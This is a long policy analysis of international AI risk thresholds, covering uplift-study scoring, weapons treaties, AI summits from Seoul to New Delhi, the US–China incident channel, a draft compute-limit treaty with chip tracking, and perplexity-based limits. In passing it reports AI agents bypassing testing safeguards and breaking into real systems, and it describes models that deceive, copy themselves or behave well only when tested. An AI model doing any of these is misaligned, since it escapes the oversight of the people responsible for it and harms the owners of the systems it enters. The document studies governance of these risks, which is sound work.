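Whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on how the study's results are rated, because that determines which rule applies. Suppose non-experts score 20, experts score 60, and non-experts with the model score 42. The gain is 22 points, which is under the 25-point limit. But 42 is more than halfway from 20 to 60, so the model crosses the threshold if the assessors compare that score with the experts' score.

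The 25-point rule can also miss several moderate gains that add up. Suppose an attack has four independent stages and a novice has a 10% chance of completing each, or 1 in 10,000 of completing them all. A model raises each chance to 34%, one point short of the limit. The novice's overall chance rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.34}{0.10}\right)^4 \approx 134$$

to about 1.3%. No stage has crossed the threshold, and neither has the attack as a whole, whose chance of success went up by only 1.3 points. Raman and colleagues do want assessors to consider how capabilities interact, but they would need an additional rule to catch this case.

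One reason for the margin is that today's safeguards are unreliable. Raman and colleagues suggest setting some thresholds without regard to safeguards, which goes beyond the Seoul commitments. They also suggest setting lower thresholds for biological and chemical weapons than for hacking, because a software patch is usually quicker and cheaper than a new physical defence.

On chemical weapons, Raman and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers made simple changes to a drug-discovery model. In under six hours it generated 40,000 toxic molecules, some of them predicted to be more toxic than known chemical warfare agents. The model was specialised, not general-purpose, and a predicted molecule is still a long way from a weapon. But a frontier model that can operate such tools for a novice may be more dangerous than either model alone, so Raman and colleagues want developers to test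 the combination.

They don't want the threshold to be so low that any detectable effect counts as intolerable, because that would give companies a reason not to look for small effects. A small gain or an uncertain result should prompt more testing. If a study estimates the gain at 18 points, with a plausible range of 8 to 28, the top of the range is over the limit, so the assessors need more volunteers.

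Raman and colleagues argue that industry can't set risk tolerances alone, and cite a survey in which 51 to 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. Yet they describe their 25-point figure as roughly equivalent to a warning level that Anthropic used at the time. If governments adopted that figure, the international threshold would come in large part from one American company. That might be acceptable, since aviation's one-in-a-billion figure was also partly arbitrary, but governments should know where the number came from.

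### Treaties on chemical weapons and AI

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives a company more to align a threshold with than the Biological Weapons Convention does. Its ban on assistance covers help to "anyone", not only to states, and it requires each party to apply the prohibitions to people and companies through criminal law. Its inspectors, who work for an organisation in The Hague, visit chemical plants as well as military sites, and a party can demand a short-notice inspection of another.

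The Chemical Weapons Convention contains numerical thresholds. For one group of chemicals with large commercial uses, governments must generally declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of one of them a year, and plants that make more than 200 tonnes can be inspected. These figures work much like a compute threshold, since they identify plants that deserve a closer look without implying that production below the threshold is safe. But they measure quantities of chemicals, so an AI developer couldn't use them to decide how much help with nerve agents is too much.

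The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024, was written specifically for AI. Article 16 requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with those three values, but does not require it to impose any. The article covers uses of AI, whereas most developers base their thresholds on capabilities. Governments may leave national security activities outside the treaty, and they can choose whether to apply its obligations directly to private companies or deal with them by other means.

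| Instrument | Main duty for a state | Does it contain a level that an AI threshold could match? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Have no biological weapons, help no other state get them, prevent them at home | No | Other parties, with no inspectors |
| Resolution 1540 | Give non-state actors no support, and adopt laws and controls against them | No | A committee of the Security Council |
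| Chemical Weapons Convention | Have no chemical weapons and help nobody get them | No, only quantities of chemicals | International inspectors |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law; assess the need for bans | No | A conference of the parties, which receives reports |

If a party to the Council of Europe convention banned a use of AI, companies based there would have a clear rule to follow. But the rule would come from that country's law, and a neighboring government could reach the opposite conclusion under the same article.

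### Why it matters who is a party

The Seoul condition that a home government be party to the agreement makes no difference for the Biological Weapons Convention. *Biological Weapons Convention*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists eight states outside the treaty: Chad, Djibouti, Egypt, Eritrea, Haiti, Israel, Somalia and Syria. None of them is home to a Seoul company. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not become parties, although the treaty opened for signature in 1972. If a developer moved its headquarters to Israel, it would no longer be expected under the Seoul wording to align its thresholds with the ban on biological weapons.

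The Council of Europe convention could affect some companies' commitments but not others'. The United States signed it in September 2024 and Canada in February 2025, but signing alone makes neither a party. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council. If Canada ratified it and China stayed out, Cohere would be expected to align with the treaty under the Seoul commitments but Zhipu would not, even if both sold similar models to the same customers. Ratification by a host government would not change either company's Seoul commitments. Similarly, if Britain joined, OpenAI would have no duty under those commitments to take account of the treaty, although British law might give it one.

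Taken literally, the word "party" also excludes Resolution 1540, because states aren't party to resolutions. But this one binds every UN member, including Israel and the others outside the Convention. A sensible company would count it anyway, because members agreed in the UN Charter, which is a treaty, to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Summit declarations on AI are agreements only in the everyday sense, so the Seoul wording doesn't cover them. A company may follow one, but it couldn't claim that doing so fulfils the promise about treaties.

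### Why the Convention has no inspectors

Governments negotiated the Convention when many doubted that biological weapons had much military value, and the United States had already renounced its own. They didn't include inspections in the treaty. The Soviet Union, one of its three depositaries, went on to run a very large secret biological weapons programme.

Inspectors would have a harder job with biological weapons than with most others. As the Georgetown Security Studies Review explains, weapons work is often indistinguishable from legitimate research, laboratories have proprietary technology to protect, and staff can clean up quickly before a visit. The equipment is also ordinary. Lewis notes that earlier control efforts even considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons.

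In the 1990s the parties began negotiating a protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks stopped. That left annual forms, known as confidence-building measures, in which states describe their laboratories and other relevant activities. *BWC confidence-building measures*, a study based on interviews with 53 experts, reports that few states take part, some submissions may be incomplete, access to many is restricted, and hardly anyone analyses them. A state that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, but the United States, China and France, home to fifteen of the twenty Seoul companies, each have a veto there. A government that thought one of these three was neglecting its duty to prevent biological weapons by leaving its AI developers alone could complain, but couldn't expect the Council to act.

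The treaty has had some value even without inspectors. Biological weapons did not become widespread in the way many commentators feared, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from the negotiations, gives the Convention much of the credit. An AI threshold could similarly influence companies before anyone can verify compliance. But the Convention banned weapons that most armies didn't want, so it may have been easier to keep than a limit on products that companies are eager to sell.

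### The American proposal to verify the treaty with AI

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was surprising because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the parties to spend less time analysing the details and use the political opening.

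The passage gave hardly any details to analyse. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a blogger with 29 years of experience at meetings on the Convention, reports that it took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that no document explained it. Nothing more followed for over two months, until American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as its first topic.

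Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual forms, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification again in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI. The delegation submitted no working paper, although the parties were discussing a new group on compliance and verification that month and could have added a proposal directly to their draft.

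Some of DiNanno's ideas are practical. Without requiring a state to admit foreign inspectors, an AI system could compare the forms with scientific papers, company records and other public information in many languages, and detect that a laboratory had bought far more equipment than its declared work needs. But the system could analyse only what states and companies reveal, and those running a secret programme would reveal as little as possible. All the parties would also have to trust the system's developer. Neither China nor the United States is likely to accept a finding against one of its laboratories from the other's model. At the Geneva event, someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how to ensure that AI verification works and how to maintain confidence in it. According to The Trench, the speakers sidestepped the questions.

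By August 2026 the American position looked closer to the old one. At the working group on strengthening the Convention, the US delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification. The White House also had fewer people to develop the idea. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that about 30 biosecurity specialists worked there at the end of the Biden administration, but that at times under Trump nobody worked on the subject full-time.

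The working group had formally agreed on 90.6% of its draft report by the second day of the August session, CBW Events reported. But the group works by consensus, and if it can't agree on the whole report, no government has to stand by the parts it accepted. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions. The August meeting ended with only a procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

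The final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Even if it succeeds completely, there would be no inspectors soon, because the draft discussed a year earlier proposed another working group to develop verification measures. The next review conference is in 2027, and the chair has warned that decisions the conference can't put into effect immediately may have to wait until the following one, in 2032.

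## Attempts by governments to agree on shared thresholds, 2024 to 2026

A company can match its threshold to an internationally agreed level only if governments first agree on one. On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies made their commitments in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union committed to work on shared thresholds, aiming to have proposals ready before the Paris summit of February 2025. The summit produced no thresholds, and the idea attracted little high-level attention until AI agents started breaking into real computer systems in 2026.

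### The promise in the Seoul Ministerial Statement

In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers at the AI Seoul Summit said they planned to work with companies, civil society and academics "to identify thresholds at which the level of risk" from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They also planned to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They stated only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, so they could have met the deadline without agreeing on any thresholds.

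The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the same day, calls the thresholds "shared", although the ministers did not. In it Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said that under the two Seoul promises companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models" and countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe". Governments would therefore identify which models are dangerous without safeguards, and each company would still decide whether its own safeguards were good enough.

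Suppose governments agreed that a model poses a severe risk once it doubles a novice's chance of making a nerve agent. A company whose model tripled that chance would know it needed safeguards. But if its own framework allowed it, the company could still release the model behind a filter that stopped only half the dangerous requests.

The ministers gave two examples of severe risk. A model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. Or it might "evade human oversight", for instance by bypassing safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission. The ministers set no level for either example, and "meaningfully" is as open to interpretation as the "significantly" in many company frameworks.

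The weapons example covers only what a model *can* do, while the oversight example also covers its "propensity", or what it tends to do. A threshold for propensity is harder to write because a model that tends to deceive people may behave perfectly whenever it detects a test.

The ministers also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions, Resolution 1540 and human rights law. The companies had not named any treaties. The ministers' list is probably the best guide to which agreements count as "relevant" in the companies' commitments, although the companies never adopted it. The list created no new duties, because the ministers added "in accordance with each state's obligations". Israel could therefore sign the statement while staying outside the Biological Weapons Convention.

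The ministers gave host governments a larger role than the companies had. They recognised a role for each government in managing risks from frontier models available in its jurisdiction, wherever the developer is based. They linked outside testing to the country where a company develops the model. They treated thresholds as a joint task for governments, companies, civil society, academics and "the international community".

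Five of the six home governments signed the statement. China took part in the discussions but didn't sign.

### The work between Seoul and Paris

In the summer of 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held a public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI. It asked whether thresholds based on computing power were appropriate, what other kinds might be useful, and what developers should have to do once a system exceeds one. The questions were sensible, but basic given that the proposals were due about half a year later.

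The other main result was a network of government AI safety institutes. Ten countries and the EU had prepared for it in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), and the network first met in San Francisco that November. In the Ministerial Statement, governments planned for their institutes to share good practices and test data and to write testing guidelines together, but didn't ask them to choose a threshold.

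The network later changed its name to one that refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety, which describes the job more accurately.

### Paris and New Delhi

France renamed its event the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda to innovation and economic opportunity. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher who attended, gives a bleak account in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a 2025 commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. He writes that the companies' safety frameworks were due at the summit, but participants had to present them in hotels around the city, at events they had hastily organised themselves. The organisers moved discussion of the new International AI Safety Report to a back room, and from the opening address onwards, speakers told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

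Dozens of governments, including China's and India's, endorsed the summit's final statement, but Britain and the United States refused to sign it. The statement acknowledges the voluntary commitments made in Seoul but contains no thresholds and doesn't renew the promise to propose any. The declaration from the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, sets no thresholds either.

### Why the work stalled

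Britain and the United States objected to the Paris statement for opposite reasons. Britain, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, rejected the statement as too weak, complaining that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and didn't deal properly with the harder questions of national security. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety", and attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation.

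The United States had also insisted that the statement leave out existential risk, the environmental effects of AI, and the United Nations, according to a report in The Times that Ó hÉigeartaigh cites. Many people at the time thought the statement's language on diversity and inclusion was another reason the United States refused to sign. The French hosts had investment to announce, including €109 billion for AI in France.

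Ó hÉigeartaigh blames a shift in political priorities that the AI safety community, himself included, had underestimated. Governments wanted to show that they were speeding AI up, and had become much less willing to regulate it.

This explains why the Paris summit dropped the subject, but not why governments had no proposals ready. President Trump had been in office for only three weeks when the summit opened, while the other signatories had had almost nine months since Seoul. Part of the reason was probably technical. The ministers had written in Seoul that they needed more empirical data on some risks, and the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed that autumn didn't know where thresholds should be. The ministers also made nobody in particular responsible for a draft, so each of the 28 signatories could reasonably wait for another to begin.

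Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against trying to revive thresholds at the Indian summit. He thought a single meeting on safety, investment, inclusion and present-day harms would produce watered-down results on all of them. He wanted a separate, narrower process for security risks, partly because American support for it would be easier to get. He also thought a major security incident might change governments' minds.

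### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models came to light in the summer of 2026. On 21 September, the leaders of Norway, Finland, 18 other countries and the European Commission responded with a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In it, they refer directly to AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained access to real systems without permission.

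They make three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory" testing before release and independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

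The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, since a company can't make anything mandatory for its rivals. The leaders presumably expect governments to do that, but don't say so.

The request for an institution goes further than anything in the Seoul statement because it attaches a consequence to a threshold, though a mild one, since states would meet but wouldn't have to stop anything. The leaders don't specify the thresholds or who would choose them.

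The choice of thresholds would have mattered seven weeks later, when Anthropic announced that it had crossed its AI research threshold. If the institution had existed and used the companies' own thresholds, states would have met to discuss a threshold that Anthropic had changed twice that year. If it had used its own thresholds, it might have convened states earlier, later or not at all. It would also have needed a rule requiring companies to tell it when they crossed a threshold.

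The main weakness of the Call is its list of signatories. As first published, the list includes only two home governments, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, which are home to three of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments. The United States, China, France, South Korea and Britain are missing. Only nine of the 27 countries behind the Seoul statement signed, although the Call remained open to other leaders. The other 11 signatories include South Africa, Kazakhstan and most of the Nordic countries.

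### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China, home to fourteen of the twenty companies, reached a separate agreement in the same week. Xi Jinping was in Washington on a state visit from 23 to 25 September. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), an AFP report, the countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The next exchange was due by November. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the same terms.

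The two sides described the deal differently and even used different names for the technology. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry continued to use "AI".

The dialogue grew out of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, shortly before the summit. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led it. Through them the dialogue has access to both presidents, which the network of safety institutes lacks, but it also means that people who negotiate tariffs are responsible for discussing model safety.

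According to now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a Hong Kong report of an interview with CNBC, Bessent hoped that protocols would lead to agreement on the main risks, such as runaway agents and non-state actors. He also held OpenAI's management, and not "a group of agents", responsible for the breach at Hugging Face. He said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked, which leaves that decision with the companies rather than their home government.

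Trump was less interested in restraint, telling reporters after the summit that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed the United States led China by at least a year and saw no reason to share anything: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

### When does an incident count?

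An incident channel is for events that have already begun, while a threshold is meant to prompt action beforehand. But a channel also needs a threshold so that officials know which events to report. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP preview of the November meetings, quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking whether an "incident" means a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. The September texts, as both governments reported them, don't define an incident or specify who would be on the line.

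The difference could matter a great deal in a crisis. If agents from an American laboratory got into a Chinese power company's network by accident, the Chinese government would see an intrusion from the United States. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, says in the AFP preview that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. A quick call might help, but only if the Americans already knew about the escape and thought it serious enough to report.

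Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people close to the Chinese negotiations. In a post republished by Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it suggested that the November talks between China and the US begin by defining "major risk" and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. It argued that without a common definition, the two countries can't coordinate anything more complicated. It also wanted rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what happens to a side that doesn't report.

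A common definition of major risk would be close to what the ministers promised in Seoul, but this time China would take part. However, the post is commentary, not an official agenda. It also quotes California state senator Jerry McNerney, who suggested that his state could go first and build trust while the federal government moves more slowly. California can't make treaties, but it already has a legal definition of catastrophic risk that it could bring to such talks.

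Bessent's plans for November were more modest. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Abiri (2026), in an opinion piece for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, wanted the talks to turn to what developers must do before release. Exchanging test methods is easier than agreeing on requirements, because neither government has to accept a limit on its own companies.

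### The November meetings

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, without any major breakthrough. Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips.

The most concrete result concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from the same interview, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and a narrower one that "no major military operation should be launched" without a human. Under the narrower version, a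 general could approve an offensive and then let drones pick their own targets.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, so nobody can check which version the presidents meant. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement is the closest the two countries have come to a red line on AI. But it limits military uses of AI, not model capabilities, and developers can't align their safety frameworks with an agreement that has no written text.

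It is unclear whether the separate dialogue between officials took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November and had held several rounds of preparation on the agenda and participants. On 24 November, Caixin still described the meeting as due that month.

There is also some doubt about what Trump wants from it. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. But in Shenzhen he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are compatible if he wants each country to regulate its own companies, in which case home governments would still set the thresholds.

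When asked whether talks with Washington were enough to govern AI globally, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The signatories of the September Call also want UN member states to build the new institution, but the American government reportedly wouldn't accept any mention of the UN in the Paris statement.

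### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, scientists, former politicians and other public figures launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. The *Global Call* proposes "clear and verifiable" red lines with robust enforcement, in an agreement that builds on companies' voluntary commitments and holds all developers of advanced AI to "shared thresholds".

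The Call lists dangers, from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, but doesn't propose any red lines. Leaving them out was probably necessary to build a broad coalition. Somebody worried about children's exposure to manipulative chatbots and somebody worried about human extinction can both sign a demand for red lines, but they might not sign each other's list. Governments therefore had about fifteen months to agree on the red lines themselves, which was the hardest part of the work. By early December 2026 they had not reached an agreement.

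The table compares the Call with what governments have agreed among themselves.

| Text | Who agreed to it | Does it state a threshold? | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | No, but it gives two examples of severe risk | Not specified; safety institutes would share test methods |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Individuals and organisations, not governments | No | Not specified, though the lines should be verifiable |
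| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | At first 20 countries and the European Commission, without the US or China | No, but states would meet when a model crosses one | Independent evaluators, and perhaps a new international institution |
| Incident channel and dialogue, September 2026 | The US and China | No, and it doesn't define an incident | Nobody |
| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | The US and China, by Bessent's account | A limit on use, in two versions | Nobody |

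The texts that cover verification in the most detail have the support of the fewest frontier developers. The United States and China could do the most to limit frontier AI, and they have agreed to talk.

### Should countries without developers have a say?

One argument for shared thresholds is that a model can hurt people anywhere, but its home government answers to its own citizens. For example, OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian government data portal. Australia has no say in OpenAI's thresholds, and the US–China channel wouldn't require anyone to warn Australia.

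Some invented figures show how far a home government's threshold could drift from the one that would suit the world. Suppose a new model brings $20 billion in benefits, half of them to people in its home country. That country has 5% of the world's population and would suffer 5% of any harm. For the world as a whole, the model is worth releasing if the expected harm is below $20 billion. A government that counted only its own citizens would compare their $10 billion in benefits with their 5% of the harm *H*, and would accept the model until

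$$0.05 \times H = 10, \quad \text{so} \quad H = 200$$

Its threshold would be $200 billion, ten times too high, even if it were perfectly honest and competent.

The gap between the home country's threshold and the world's depends on the type of harm. An epidemic might spread roughly in line with population, but hackers target places with more computers and money. If the home country would suffer 30% of the damage from cyberattacks, its threshold falls to about $33 billion, much closer to the world's $20 billion. Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly writes that the United States, China and Britain have far more digital infrastructure to protect than any criminal group does, and so have a reason to cooperate against such groups. This exposure may also help explain why the American government built its classified threshold around hacking. Countries without developers have more reason to worry about how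 home governments handle biological risks than cyber risks.

The usual reply is that countries without frontier developers can offer little in return for restraint. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and got access to civilian nuclear technology in exchange. A similar promise from Moldova not to build a frontier model would be worth little, because nobody expects it to build one. Trump's remarks about not opening up while in the lead show how a government in a strong position may view such an offer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the AFP preview, considers even a grand bargain between the United States and China "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

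This reply is only about bargaining power. Kenya's weak position helps to explain why the September Call is a request rather than a deal, but it doesn't answer the moral argument that it is unfair to expose Kenyans to a risk they had no part in accepting.

The reply is also less true of some signatories than of others. The EU can keep a model out of a very large market. The Netherlands is home to the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the Emirates have money and data centres. These governments could make access to these conditional on a threshold, though none offered or threatened to do so in the Call. Doing so would also lose them business and delay their own access to the best models, and the Call's signatories were already worried about a widening gap in who benefits from AI.

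The United States and China are in a better position, because each would value the other's restraint. Either could promise to hold its developers to a threshold for as long as the other did the same, much as Anthropic now makes some of its promises depend on what its rivals do. But each would need a way to check whether the other's developers had stopped.

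## A draft treaty with computing limits: how alignment could be verified

If the United States and China agreed on a shared threshold, each would want proof about the other's government as well as its companies, because officials might prefer not to look too closely at their own leading firms. A verifier would have to establish four things:

| What the verifier must establish | Evidence | Who has it |
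|---|---|---|
| The developer's written threshold matches the agreement | Both texts, and the developer's reasons | Mostly the public, unless one of the texts is secret |
| The model is below the threshold | Test results, or records of training and chip use | The developer and its data centre |
| The developer acted if the model was not | Dated decisions, and records of what the chips did afterwards | The developer and its staff |
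| The home government kept its own promises | Inspection and enforcement records, and any sites it didn't declare | That government, and perhaps other countries' spies |

A country can pass some of these checks and fail others. For example, a company might copy the agreed threshold into its framework word for word, test a new model honestly, find that it exceeds the limit and tell its home government. If officials then ignored the report because the company was about to win a large export contract, the country would pass the first two checks but would still have broken its promise.

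Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty with checks on both companies and governments. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, and consider a halt the only acceptable protection against AI that humans can't control. Their draft would ban building artificial superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until people know how to build it safely. They accept that governments currently lack the will to sign it.

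### What the draft requires

The draft limits the number of operations used in training:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is banned.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must first report its code, its data and the operations it expects to use. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, must approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
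- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without asking.

The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's computing threshold and a hundredth of California's, and those laws use their thresholds only to decide which developers have duties. A technical body could allow exceptions to the ban, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

To enforce the limits, governments would track chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Governments would update their registers of these chips at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because few companies make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors.

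Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing. They could use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, or rerun a declared job to see whether it gives the declared result. If they couldn't tell whether chips were training a banned model, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

A company could align its threshold with the draft treaty in the strictest sense by writing the treaty's computing limit into its own framework. A verifier wouldn't have to prove intent, because an unauthorised run above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. By contrast, under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, the same biological agent can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose.

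### Why limit computation?

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much computing is used to train them. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so a developer might discover that it had broken a capability limit only after the dangerous model already existed. Developers can estimate the number of training operations in advance. Large training runs also need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide.

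A numerical limit also leaves less to argue about. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. That limit was easier to apply than a promise to avoid "excessively large" tests would have been.

The weakness of computing limits is that operations cause no harm themselves and are only loosely linked to capability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier. A rule covering only models above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's and South Korea's laws, would have missed them.

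### From chips to days

The cap of 16 chips is meant to make a banned training run impractically slow on hardware that nobody monitors. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, and twice that at 8-bit precision. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training and chips that achieve half their top speed, so each chip again manages about 989 trillion. Sixteen of them would reach the ban after

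$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

or about two years. They would reach 10²², where monitoring starts, in 7.3 days. A secret data centre with 10,000 chips would reach the ban in about 28 hours, which is why the draft puts so much effort into finding chips.

Suppose better algorithms let developers get the same capability from a tenth of the operations. A model that took 10²⁴ operations to train would then take 10²³, and the 16 unmonitored chips could finish it in 73 days. To restore the original protection, governments would have to lower the ban to 10²³ operations and the permitted cluster to one or two chips. They would also have to start monitoring at 10²¹ operations, which 16 chips reach in under 18 hours.

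Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of 3 each year, or tenfold in just over two years. They chose the limit with the algorithms of August 2025 in mind. If the trend holds, a training run at the limit in December 2026 would match one of about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in August 2025. That is more than DeepSeek-V3 took to train, and they counted that model as close to the state of the art, so the margin they left would be gone by then.

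Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 by itself. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips. This ban is much harder to check, because people can develop a promising idea without a data centre. It is also much vaguer, because it covers research that would "materially advance" superintelligence.

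### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

A limit on the result of training wouldn't need lowering each time algorithms improved. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next, then over $n$ tokens

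$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

On OpenAI's main test text, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's loss is equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the later model's to choosing among 2.1.

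Pachocki wanted developers to agree on a first limit that none would cross until they had reached some concrete milestone in monitoring AI. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed a series of capability thresholds and thought perplexity, "alongside other evaluations", was the most promising basis for them. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

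Neither text gives a number for the first limit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that Pachocki also didn't specify the milestone or who would verify it. The 30 November post left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

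Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own losses and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code, and the loss doesn't register the improvement. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, with scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally:

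| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
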